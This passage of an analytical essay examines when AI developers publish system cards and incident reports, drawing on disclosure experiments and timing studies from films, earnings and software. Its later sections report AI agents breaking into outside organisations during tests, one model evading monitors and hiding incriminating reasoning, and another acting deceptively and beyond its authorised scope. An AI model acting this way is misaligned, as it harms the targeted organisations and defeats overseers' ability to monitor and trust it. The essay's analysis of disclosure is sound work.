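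Auctions also seem to encourage unraveling. In their review of earlier work, Jin and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which sellers could reveal or hide an asset's quality from competing bidders. The prices and qualities of the hidden assets unraveled. Jin and colleagues prefer their own simpler game as a test because auctions introduce bidding errors. But AI developers sell to competing buyers, so the auction result can't be dismissed.

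Two other experiments in the same review suggest limits to learning. In Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011), senders could be vague. Senders with middling news sometimes were, and receivers didn't draw the right conclusion. Li and Schipper (2018) found that participants who had learned the game with one set of possible numbers had trouble applying what they had learned to another set. By analogy, a buyer who has learned to be suspicious when a system card is missing may not think to be suspicious when an incident report is missing.

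### A market for AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the products of hidden quality were AI systems. The 330 online participants each made 30 decisions, ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth $0.10. Good systems were right 90% of the time and "lemons" 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the experimenters didn't tell participants how many.

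With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy label. Every system with a low label was a lemon, but a third of the lemons had a high label. With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the lemons. Only participants who faced nine lemons got full disclosure.

Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time and so earn 16.5 coins per decision. The table compares that with what they should earn by delegating. It also shows the measured benefit of the labels.

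| Lemons among ten systems | Expected coins per decision, random system | Expected coins per decision, system with a high label | Measured gain from labels, in coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 | 24.2 | 36 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 24 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 8 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

A gain of 36 coins is a little over one extra correct answer in ten. The labels worked by steering people to better systems, cutting the odds that a delegated decision went to a lemon by about 91% with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. They didn't measurably change how often people delegated, even with six lemons, where a typical participant stood to gain from delegating only if the systems were labelled. Across the groups with and without labels, people delegated 60% of decisions with three lemons, when nearly all of them should have delegated every time, and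 33% with nine, when most should never have delegated.

In Erlei and colleagues' estimates, labels recovered just under two thirds of what participants lost when the number of lemons doubled, which is weaker than their conclusion that partial disclosure offset the doubling. Without labels, going from three lemons to six cost participants 39 coins per ten decisions. With labels, participants facing six lemons were still 14 coins worse off than those facing three lemons without labels.

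Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions in the nine-lemon market. Yet participants who could see which system was good delegated only 58% of their decisions to AI, and earned about 147 coins less than the possible 810 over the session. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust are plausible reasons, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The experimenters chose what to disclose in this experiment, so a missing label gave buyers no reason to suspect a system. The results show what buyers lose when quality is hidden and that a rough but honest label helps, but not whether buyers would punish a developer for staying silent while its rivals published. The labels were also more trustworthy than most benchmark scores, because no seller had picked the test.

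### Experiments that vary the date

In the experiments by Jin, Farina, Erlei and their colleagues, senders can no longer disclose by the time anyone has to act on their silence. Dong and Huang (2026) registered a design, *An Experimental Study of Dynamic Disclosure Games*, that lets senders choose when to disclose. They planned for 360 participants in six groups, playing 30 rounds with a new partner each round. The registration dates from March 2026, before the sessions, so it contains no results.

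Two of the groups test Dye's idea that a silent sender may have nothing to disclose. Each sender draws a ball from an urn of 100. A white ball means the sender has no evidence, and the remaining balls are split equally between green and red. The urn has 70 white balls in the first group and 30 in the second. If senders show green and hide red, on average 15 of every 85 silent senders (18%) in the first group are hiding something, compared with 35 of every 65 (54%) in the second. Receivers who reason well should therefore treat silence much more harshly in the second group.

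In another two groups, the sender may receive evidence at two stages and can disclose after each. The last two groups use the same urns but allow only one decision, at the end, so comparing them with the two-stage groups isolates the effect of being able to disclose early. According to the registration, disclosing early should in theory harm the sender. Any early disclosure would therefore depart from theory, perhaps because people feel that openness deserves credit.

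Dong and Huang expect to detect differences of about 12 points on a 100-point scale in what receivers guess after silence. That should be enough to show whether receivers notice how likely the sender is to have evidence. The experiment would miss a subtle inference from dates, such as the 0.3-point effect in the earlier example based on Guttman and colleagues' model.

### What the laboratory leaves out

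In the secret-number game, partners changed every round, so senders could not build reputations. A receiver could not learn that a particular sender always hid 2s, and a sender caught hiding one lost nothing in later rounds. Outsiders watch the same few AI developers for years, which should make them better at spotting a developer that goes quiet only when its results are bad. But a developer can also build the habit of reticence that Grubb described, which makes its later silences harder to interpret.

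Laboratory participants probably look more sceptical than real outsiders because the experiments have no dates. When a model comes out without a system card, a buyer can suppose that the card is on its way, and sometimes it is. The receivers in these games could not expect a later disclosure and still judged silence too generously.

Regulators and professional buyers may read silence better than students do. Higher stakes alone had little effect in the secret-number game, so the bigger difference may be that professionals can ask the sender questions, such as why there was no report, while receivers in the laboratory can't.

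No third party in these games comments on a sender's silence, the way Anthropic's head of safeguards commented on OpenAI's slow report to Australia. The closest test came at the end of Jin and colleagues' sessions, when they showed some participants how often senders had reported and withheld each number over the 45 rounds. Guesses after silence didn't fall in the next five rounds, and if anything they rose slightly. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases without safety results provides similar information, and on this evidence publishing it may change few minds by itself. A rival also has a reason to tell buyers what the silence probably means.

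## Field studies of timing in other industries

Film studios, listed companies, software makers and inventors also choose when outsiders learn about their products. Researchers have measured how those choices affected ticket sales, share prices, software fixes and rivals. Because the firms chose their own dates, each study has to separate the effect of timing from differences between the firms that chose different dates.

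### Films that critics didn't see in time

Studios normally show a film to critics before it opens, but they sometimes skip this when they expect bad reviews. Critics' ratings then appear only on the Monday after the opening weekend. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) used these "cold openings" to test whether audiences judge withheld films as harshly as unraveling requires. Studios have few reasons to skip critics' screenings other than expecting bad reviews. According to an earlier draft of the paper, a screening costs thousands of dollars, against a median production budget of $35 million, and studios almost always try films out on test audiences. Moviegoers therefore can't suppose, as investors in Dye's model can, that the studio may have nothing to report.

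If audiences reasoned correctly, studios would earn no extra money by opening a film cold, that is, without showing it to critics first. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), by Brown and colleagues, covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios opened 163 of them cold, and critics rated these about 32 points lower than the others on a 100-point scale. For the 1,303 films with full data, Brown and colleagues compared cold-opened films with screened films that had the same critics' score, controlling for budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars, genre and release date.

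| Period | Share of films opened cold | Extra revenue, opening weekend | Extra revenue, whole US run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 6% | 6% (could be chance) | 13% (could be chance) |
| 2006–2009 | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| Whole decade | 10% | 23% | 34% |

Studios didn't choose films for cold opening at random, and they never cold open excellent films, so nobody knows what those would earn without reviews. Brown and colleagues therefore also estimated each film's chance of opening cold and compared films with similar chances. The revenue gap widened to between 35% and 55%, but it disappeared when the comparison covered only 2000–2005. A hidden advantage, such as a trailer that makes an awful film look great, could still explain the extra revenue. Studios with such a trailer would probably advertise heavily, but cold-opened films with unusually large advertising budgets earned less, which counts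 against that explanation.

Other patterns suggest that audiences were fooled. IMDb users rated cold-opened films about half a point lower, out of ten, than comparable films screened for critics, as one would expect if they had expected better films. The extra revenue from cold opening was also smaller in Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews were out.

The earlier draft fitted a model in which each moviegoer follows the unraveling argument for a limited number of steps. The average was 1.12 steps, which implies that about a third took none and inferred nothing from a missing review. Studios behaved as though audiences took about eight steps, so they opened far fewer films cold than would have been profitable. They may have realized this later, since cold openings became much more common from 2006. The studios' silence lasted only three days, but in the draft's data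 first-weekend revenue carried over into the following weeks.

### How much bad news companies hold back

Outsiders cannot see what a company's managers know, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, used share prices to infer whether managers delay bad news. If managers release good news immediately but hold back bad news until there is too much to hide, each bad announcement should contain more news and move the price further. The study found that prices did fall more on bad news than they rose on good news.

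Investors who react more strongly to losses could produce the same pattern. However, *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper from the Taiwanese university NYCU, notes that the gap narrowed after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a 2000 US rule that stopped companies from briefing favoured investors first. Ending private leaks of good news would have narrowed the gap, but the rule wouldn't have changed a general fear of losses.

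Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, betting that the price will fall. In *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) used short selling that ordinary factors don't explain as a sign of bad news that managers hadn't published. By this measure, managers generally withheld bad news, but less so when they risked being sued.

Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimate the rate by fitting a model like Dye's to managers' yearly earnings forecasts. Of every 100 managers, 35 face some obstacle to publishing, such as having learned nothing. The other 65 could publish, but 11 of them (17%) don't. So 11 of the 46 silent managers, or 24%, are withholding information.

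In the simplest version of Dye's model, with evenly spread scores and the same 65% chance that a manager has one, 37% of managers who have a score would withhold it. Real managers seem to have withheld less often, though both figures depend on the models used to produce them. Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that managers who care about the share price withhold a third less than they otherwise would, because investors are suspicious of silence.

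Rajgopal (2006) studied 96 American firms that publicly stopped forecasting their quarterly earnings per share. Their share prices fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement, and the fall was linked to poor performance afterwards. Investors evidently treated the announced silence as bad news, and on average they were right, whereas Buhai's model treats an announced silence as uninformative. The firms had already been doing badly and chose when to stop. A developer that announced its quiet periods long before it knew its results might avoid that reaction.

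Even a lasting silence doesn't reliably identify weak firms. Aghamolla, Corona and Zheng (2019, *No Reliance on Guidance*) report that both high-performing and troubled companies withhold forecasts. In their model, a forecast's accuracy shows a manager's ability, and only managers of middling ability issue forecasts, so the best and the worst both stay silent.

### Bad news on quiet days

Companies must report their earnings every quarter, but they can do it on a day when few people are paying attention. In *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet found that 60% of the share price response to Friday announcements was delayed, compared with 40% on other weekdays. Trading volume was also 10% lower around Friday announcements. They concluded that the weekend distracts investors.

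The dispute that followed should caution anyone interpreting AI developers' release dates. *Are Friday announcements special?* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) separated firms that had ever announced on a Friday from firms that never had. If Fridays caused the weaker response, the two groups should have drawn the same response from Monday to Thursday. Instead, the Friday group drew a weaker response on every weekday, across five kinds of announcement including mergers and dividend changes. Within that group, the response was no different on Fridays than on other days. Investors were responding to the type of firm, so the earlier comparison was wrong to attribute the effect to the day.

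Managers may try to release bad news on Fridays even if investors pay no less attention then. Simmons's *Ed deHaan* (2014) describes a study by deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock of more than 120,000 quarterly announcements from 2000 to 2011. They measured attention by counting news articles, downloads of company filings and Google searches, and by timing analysts' updates. Attention fell after trading hours and on days when many companies reported, but not on Fridays. Companies nonetheless announced significantly worse earnings at all three times. Firms also often move their announcement dates for harmless reasons, so a suspicious move rarely stands out. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely and colleagues found that the worst news came out on Friday evenings and that insiders then traded in the direction of that news.

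*Calendar rotations* (Noh, So and Verdi, 2021) tests whether dates matter in themselves by using date changes that firms did not choose. A firm that always reports on the fourth Thursday of the month reports on the 22nd if the month begins on a Thursday and on the 28th if it begins on a Friday, whatever its results are. Announcements that the calendar moved earlier received more attention from the media and investors. Timing therefore has a real effect, even though the Friday evidence for it was faulty.

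Investors also miss information in dates that firms do choose. *Unspoken Signals*, published by Wall Street Horizon, which supplies such dates, summarises a study by So of about 19,000 changes to announced earnings dates over eight years. Firms that postponed tended to report worse earnings. According to Wall Street Horizon's *Time Will Tell*, shares of firms that brought their date forward beat those of firms that postponed by 2.6 percentage points over the next month. If investors had understood the postponements, they would have sold straight away, leaving no such gap. This suggests that an AI system card that misses a promised date deserves more attention than one that never had a date.

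### Software flaws that outsiders make public

With films and earnings, the firm usually controls when the news comes out. In software, an outsider often finds a flaw and can publish it before the vendor has a repair ready. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora and colleagues (2010), used records from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws. It found that, at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet repaired a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor had a 4% chance of repairing a secret flaw each week, the repair would take 25 weeks on average. If the flaw were public, the weekly chance would be about 10% and the average about ten weeks.

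Outsiders may be quicker to publish flaws that vendors would have hurried to fix anyway, which would exaggerate the effect. But the direction of the effect fits Hauser's model, in which firms put more into quality when they can't hide problems.

Publishing a software flaw before it is fixed also alerts attackers to it. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examines a random sample of 312 publicly catalogued flaws in Java software. The researchers rebuilt each flaw's timeline by hand from records, code repositories and links. Most vendors released a fix before announcing the flaw. They often released it on several platforms at different times, so some users probably waited longer than others.

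Silence about a security weakness is normal while the repair is pending, and outsiders shouldn't hold it against a developer. Once the repair is released, the developer no longer has that excuse. The excuse is also weaker if people have already downloaded the model's weights.

### Patents and what rivals learn

A developer may hide a good result from rivals, who also read its announcements. American patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months and then become public. A firm that issues a press release about a pending application is therefore choosing how much earlier its rivals find out. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models that choice.

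The effect of an announcement depends on how rivals respond in the market and in their research. In some industries, a firm that hears its competitor has become more efficient cuts its own production, which helps the competitor. In others, it lowers its prices to match, which hurts the competitor. News of a patent can discourage a rival that fears infringing it, or encourage one that is working on something similar and now knows it can be done. The model therefore predicts more announcements where rivals cut production and where firms' research has little in common.

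Angenendt and Ganglmair searched American press releases from 2015 to 2021 and found 1,797 that announced pending applications. They sorted 310 industries by how listed firms' profits responded to competitors' sales. At least one firm made an announcement in 35.2% of the industries where rivals tend to retreat, and in 29.8% of those where they tend to fight back. A difference of five percentage points across so few industries could easily be chance. The regressions, which use the strength of the reaction and control for the share of very small firms, provide stronger evidence of a difference. They imply that the odds of an announcement are about 40% lower in a typical industry where rivals tend to fight back. Industries whose firms sell more similar products also had fewer announcements.

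The industries also differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that competition caused the difference. It is still relevant to AI, where the leading developers work on very similar systems. News that one of them has found a working method would encourage the others to try it. A developer may therefore keep quiet about a strong result, and outsiders who took its silence as bad news would be wrong.

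### Audiences, investors and bystanders

Of these field results, those for films are closest to the laboratory findings. In the film model, about a third of moviegoers are completely naive, close to the 40% calculated for the secret-number game without feedback. Moviegoers did get feedback by seeing the films, but the extra revenue from cold openings grew over the decade. Like participants in Farina and colleagues' urn game, they stayed too trusting despite feedback. Films screened for critics can also be bad, so one disappointing film doesn't teach moviegoers to distrust a missing review.

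Investors look more like the experienced receivers in the secret-number game, and their suspicion restrains managers. They are worse at inferring what a postponed earnings date means, a task that participants in the completed experiments never faced.

Performance results for AI models most resemble the film case because customers can try a model on the day it comes out. A developer that withholds poor benchmark scores can keep customers uninformed only briefly, though a weekend was long enough for film studios to benefit. Safety problems may take months to appear, and they may hurt people who never used the model, such as the Australian agency whose website an OpenAI model entered. A moviegoer who correctly infers from missing reviews that a film is bad stays home, but a company that correctly infers a safety problem from a missing report may still buy the model because it expects others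 to bear the harm. In that case, better reasoning by buyers would do little to discourage developers from withholding safety results.

The nearest field evidence on such harm comes from medicines. Health regulators issue alerts when they discover new side effects. *The Friday Effect* (Diestre, Barber and Santaló, 2020) reports that people shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media and that newspapers and other outlets ran 23% to 66% fewer articles about them. It estimates that moving Friday alerts to another weekday would cut drug-related deaths by 22% to 36%. Friday was the most common day for alerts between 1999 and 2016, and firms that had lobbied the US Food and Drug Administration were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts come out on a Friday.

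Companies that lobby, and their drugs, may differ from the rest, so the mistake in the earnings studies is possible here too. A stricter test would use alerts whose weekday nobody chose, as Noh and colleagues did with earnings announcements.

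## How AI developers have timed their publications

Studies of films and share prices use thousands of dated decisions. AI developers have made far fewer, and the date a developer learned something is usually private. Release dates and system card dates are public, so the record starts with them.

### Release dates and system card dates

| Model | Developer | Release | System card | Days between |
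|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025, as a preview | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | up to 42 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | by 12 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | probably 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 9 July 2026 | none at launch | |
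| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | 12 August 2026 | none at launch | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | about 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | probably 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

Most of the card dates come from the cards themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also says that the model is being released on the card's date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date that Rojas (2026) gives for the launch in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The two Anthropic rows marked "probably 0" are inferred. The 5.1 card describes the release in the present tense, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows that the company suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, so the model had launched by then.

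The gap between Grok 4's release and its model card may, by contrast, be shorter than the published dates suggest. Microsoft, which offers the model on its cloud service, gives 9 July 2025 as the release date. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" on 20 August, so an earlier version may have existed. There was no card on 17 July, when Nolan wrote about the launch, so the gap was between 8 and 42 days.

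OpenAI and Anthropic published every card in the table on or near release day, while Google and xAI did not. Similarly, Michaely and colleagues found that the weak response to Friday earnings announcements was due to the firms, not the day. Outsiders should therefore compare a late card with that developer's usual timing, which can change. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, its research assistant, weeks after the product in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with no card of its own. The table's average gap would mean little, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 became well known through complaints about them.

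The table would be hard to extend for Google's models because Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a page that lists all of the company's cards, gives only the date of each card's latest update. It dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card to 27 June 2025, which would make the gap 94 days instead of 22. It dates the Gemini 4 Argon card to 13 October 2026, which may not be when the card first appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic keep change logs, so readers can recover the original dates.

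Those logs also show errors in cards published on release day. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card a day after publishing it, removing a quotation that had come from a different model. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, with the wrong settings, and the incorrect scores stayed in the card for 19 days. A developer that took three more weeks might have caught such errors before publication, so some delay improves accuracy.

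A card published on time can still report bad results. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to. Comparing publication dates would miss this evidence of candour. Readers who stop at the launch post see much less of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discusses safety in the sixth of its seven parts, after office work, coding and computer use.

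### Two late cards

On 2 April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was available but its model card was not, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published two weeks later, set out a policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, which for the 2.5 series would follow general availability, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Google thus treated the preview as something less than a release, although anyone could use it.

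This explanation rules out unfinished tests, the most common innocent reason for a late card. If the results existed on 25 March, writing and approval took the three weeks. In Dye's terms, outsiders who believed the spokesperson should have been certain that Google held a result, and unraveling would have them assume the worst. Few people would assume the worst about a company that has just promised a report, and the simple models leave out promises. But a promise can also damage a developer's reputation if the developer is slow to keep it. Fortune (2025) reported in August that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and after three weeks it had published only a simplified six-page card.

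Microsoft later ran its own safety tests on Grok 4 and found it "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards). A sceptical reader would have guessed as much in July from the missing card. This is one case, and Microsoft compared Grok 4 with models it had chosen to sell, but outsiders have rarely tested whether a developer's silence about safety reflected poor results.

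Forkast noted that Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 without a model card, although the company had advertised it as "Opus-class", a comparison with Anthropic's large models. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the next release lacked one too. With each repetition, outsiders can infer less about the particular model from a missing card, as Grubb's account of reticence predicts, but more about the company.

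### Scores and incidents that never appear

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a group of mostly academic researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, which release dates and card dates don't measure. In the December 2025 edition the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and xAI scored 14. The researchers changed many of the questions between editions, so the fall doesn't cleanly measure a change in behaviour. The index also doesn't measure lateness, since a developer that publishes just before the researchers' deadline scores the same as one that published the same information on launch day.

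Publication dates don't always reveal that a company has chosen which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by letting people vote between two anonymous answers, allowed some companies to test several private versions and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each got a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of any such advantage would be real. But outsiders see one score on launch day and no period of silence that might make them suspicious, much like the receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment who saw one good ball picked from fifty.

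The best count for incidents comes from company filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked whether listed companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Two AI models sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and a person checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

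| | Filings before the incident mentioned that type of risk | Filings before the incident didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Company didn't disclose it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies rarely changed their disclosures after an incident. In 1,049 cases, the company had not previously mentioned that type of risk, and it did so afterwards in only 99 (9%). Companies revised a warning to refer to the specific incident after about 1% of incidents, and they reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the first type of harm both before and after the incident, but did not mention the second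 type at either time.

The disclosure rule explains much of this. American companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so they covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. The 50% figure also depends on how strictly one matches risks. If a filing that mentioned any AI harm counted as a warning, 26% of incidents would still have had no warning. But almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so the 845 figure is generous.

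Because nearly every company is silent about nearly all incidents, outsiders can infer almost nothing about a company from its silence on any one incident. The databases contain only incidents that somebody made public, so the true share that companies report themselves may be even lower.

### Do developers go quiet before a release?

These counts don't test one prediction of Buhai's model. In the run-up to a major release, a developer should publish fewer signals, and the scores it does publish should be less spread out. On release, both the number of signals and the spread of scores should jump. Buhai would count only what developers publish themselves, such as benchmark posts, system cards, release notes and incident reports, and ignore news coverage and leaks.

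The proposed test is an event study, a method that lines up many events as though they had all happened at the same time. Month 0 is the month of a major release, month −1 the month before, and so on. For developer *i* in month τ relative to its release, the equation is

signals(i, τ) = Σ β(ℓ) × [τ = ℓ] + α(i) + γ(calendar month) + error

The bracket equals 1 when τ is the month ℓ and 0 otherwise. α(i) accounts for some developers publishing more than others in general, and γ accounts for busy and slow periods across the industry. After these adjustments, β(ℓ) shows how much more or less developers publish in each month around a release. According to Buhai, flat or rising counts before the release would refute the prediction.

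No published work shows that anyone has run the test yet. The equation leaves out month −1, the month before a release, so it measures every other month against that one. Suppose a developer normally publishes 8 signals a month, but 3 in the month before a release and 15 in the release month. The estimates would be +5 for the earlier months and +12 for the release month. The dip before the release would therefore show up as positive estimates for the earlier months, not as a negative number.

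The measure of spread has a worse problem. Buhai sets it to zero for a month with one signal and treats it as missing for a month with none. When a developer publishes less, months with one signal become more common, so the measured spread falls even if the scores vary as much as ever. When the developer publishes nothing, the month drops out of the analysis. The predicted fall in spread therefore adds little evidence beyond the fall in the number of signals.

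Even a clear dip followed by a jump would have ordinary explanations. A developer can't publish scores for a model it hasn't announced, the staff who write benchmark posts are busy with the launch, and the launch post and system card appear on the same day. These would produce Buhai's pattern even at a company that wasn't thinking about its reputation. Months are also too coarse a unit. Google's list has at least one Gemini card for every month from February to November 2026, so the month before one release is usually the month of another. And a model the developer decides not to release has no month 0, so the analysis leaves out the cases where silence may have mattered most.

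A weekly count that separates performance signals from safety signals would be more informative. So would a test of another of Buhai's predictions, that the deeper the silence, the more sharply customers take up the product at the adoption cutoff. That test would need usage figures, most of which developers hold.

Two releases at the end of the summer of 2026 don't fit the quiet pattern. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full account of a serious break-in by its agents, eight days before it released GPT-6 Astra. In the same week that it published the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training after its own incidents. Both developers put out some of their worst safety news of the year just before a launch. One reason, based on Guttman and colleagues' model, is that a developer that needs to be well regarded now has less to gain by waiting. Another is that both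 developers' incidents were already public, and customers would have asked about them.

### How fast incidents came out

The break-in that OpenAI described was the largest in a series of similar incidents. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that during an internal test of hacking ability in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents reached a shared message board, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The date and first public account are known for three of that summer's incidents.

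| Developer and target | When it happened | First public account | Gap | What came before the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | about 9–12 July 2026 | 21 July | 9 to 12 days | Hugging Face had detected an intrusion a week earlier |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics site | 18 June 2026 | late September | about 14 weeks | OpenAI had emailed the agency on 10 September |
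| Google, three companies | May 2026 | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks | *The Wall Street Journal* had made an inquiry |

The details on Hugging Face's detection and on Google come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which includes a dated list of the year's incidents. The gap was short where the victim had already noticed something and long where it apparently hadn't. OpenAI had both a short and a long gap in the same summer, so a lasting trait of the company can't explain the difference. Hauser's model offers an explanation, since hiding the Hugging Face break-in would have taken effort and probably failed, while the Australian one stayed hidden without any effort. The comparison is imperfect, though, because OpenAI didn't know about the Australian breach for the first eight weeks.

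OpenAI published its full account 45 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and there are innocent reasons for the delay. The agents had got out through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, and describing it before the maker had fixed it would have helped attackers. OpenAI also had tens of thousands of agents' records to go through. It published on the same day as an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and the reviewers needed time too. The public had already learned the essential fact from the first notice, on 21 July.

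On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August it emerged that a Meta model had got into another company during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration in a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. Acharya and colleagues predict such a cluster because, after bad news about a rival, a developer looks better disclosing its own bad news than staying silent. In their model, however, the developer already has the news and is waiting to release it. Anthropic seems to have found its incidents by searching for them, and a rival's accident is a good reason to start a search.

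Google fits the prediction less well. It stayed silent while three rivals disclosed similar events, and reported its own only after a newspaper asked, roughly two months after OpenAI's notice. In the model, a developer might stay silent because its news is even worse than outsiders now fear, but what Google eventually described was no worse than what its rivals had disclosed. Gemini had guessed a password at one company and found passwords and credentials in a public repository in the other two cases. Perhaps Google had not known about the break-ins, had treated them as a testing matter and never considered telling anyone, or had hoped nobody would ask.

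Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July but did not disclose its response until the start of September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) added that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

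A developer interested only in its reputation would have announced the pause while it was happening, because outsiders find such a sacrifice persuasive. Anthropic may have kept quiet because attackers would have learned from an announcement that its systems needed work. Its silence also kept outsiders from monitoring whether the pause held. Axios noted that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests, which makes the incidents a poorer guide to what customers' models would do.

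### Models that developers held back

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model in 2026 and told outsiders very different amounts about it. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that, according to *The Deferral Trap*, defenders could use its hacking skill before less careful developers had models with the same abilities.

Anthropic's 244-page card for a model few people can use is unusual because outsiders can read it as both evidence of caution and an advertisement for the most capable model the company had ever built. Staying off the market costs revenue, which a careless developer would have less reason to give up. Anthropic's stated reason for holding the model back was security, and this was not an excuse for lateness, since partners needed time to repair the flaws that the model could find.

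How long Anthropic held Mythos back depends on which dates one counts from and to. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in October that it had held the model back for four months. The card for Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, came nine weeks after the 7 April card and fifteen weeks after internal use began on 24 February. Counting four months requires either an earlier start date, which only Anthropic can supply, or a later end date.

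*The Wall Street Journal* reported OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra before the company confirmed it on 28 September. CBS News quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones but worse at staying within its scope. The Indian Express, drawing on the *Journal*'s report, wrote that OpenAI had planned an October release, and that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and sometimes didn't disclose what it had done.

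The timing suited OpenAI in some respects. It had spent September answering for the German wiki and the Australian breach, and it published its account of the breach that same Monday. Its developer conference and a meeting of AI executives with President Trump were both the next day. A company with a damaged reputation for care gains more than most from publicly refusing a release. But if the newspaper forced the announcement, OpenAI didn't pick the day and might otherwise not have announced anything.

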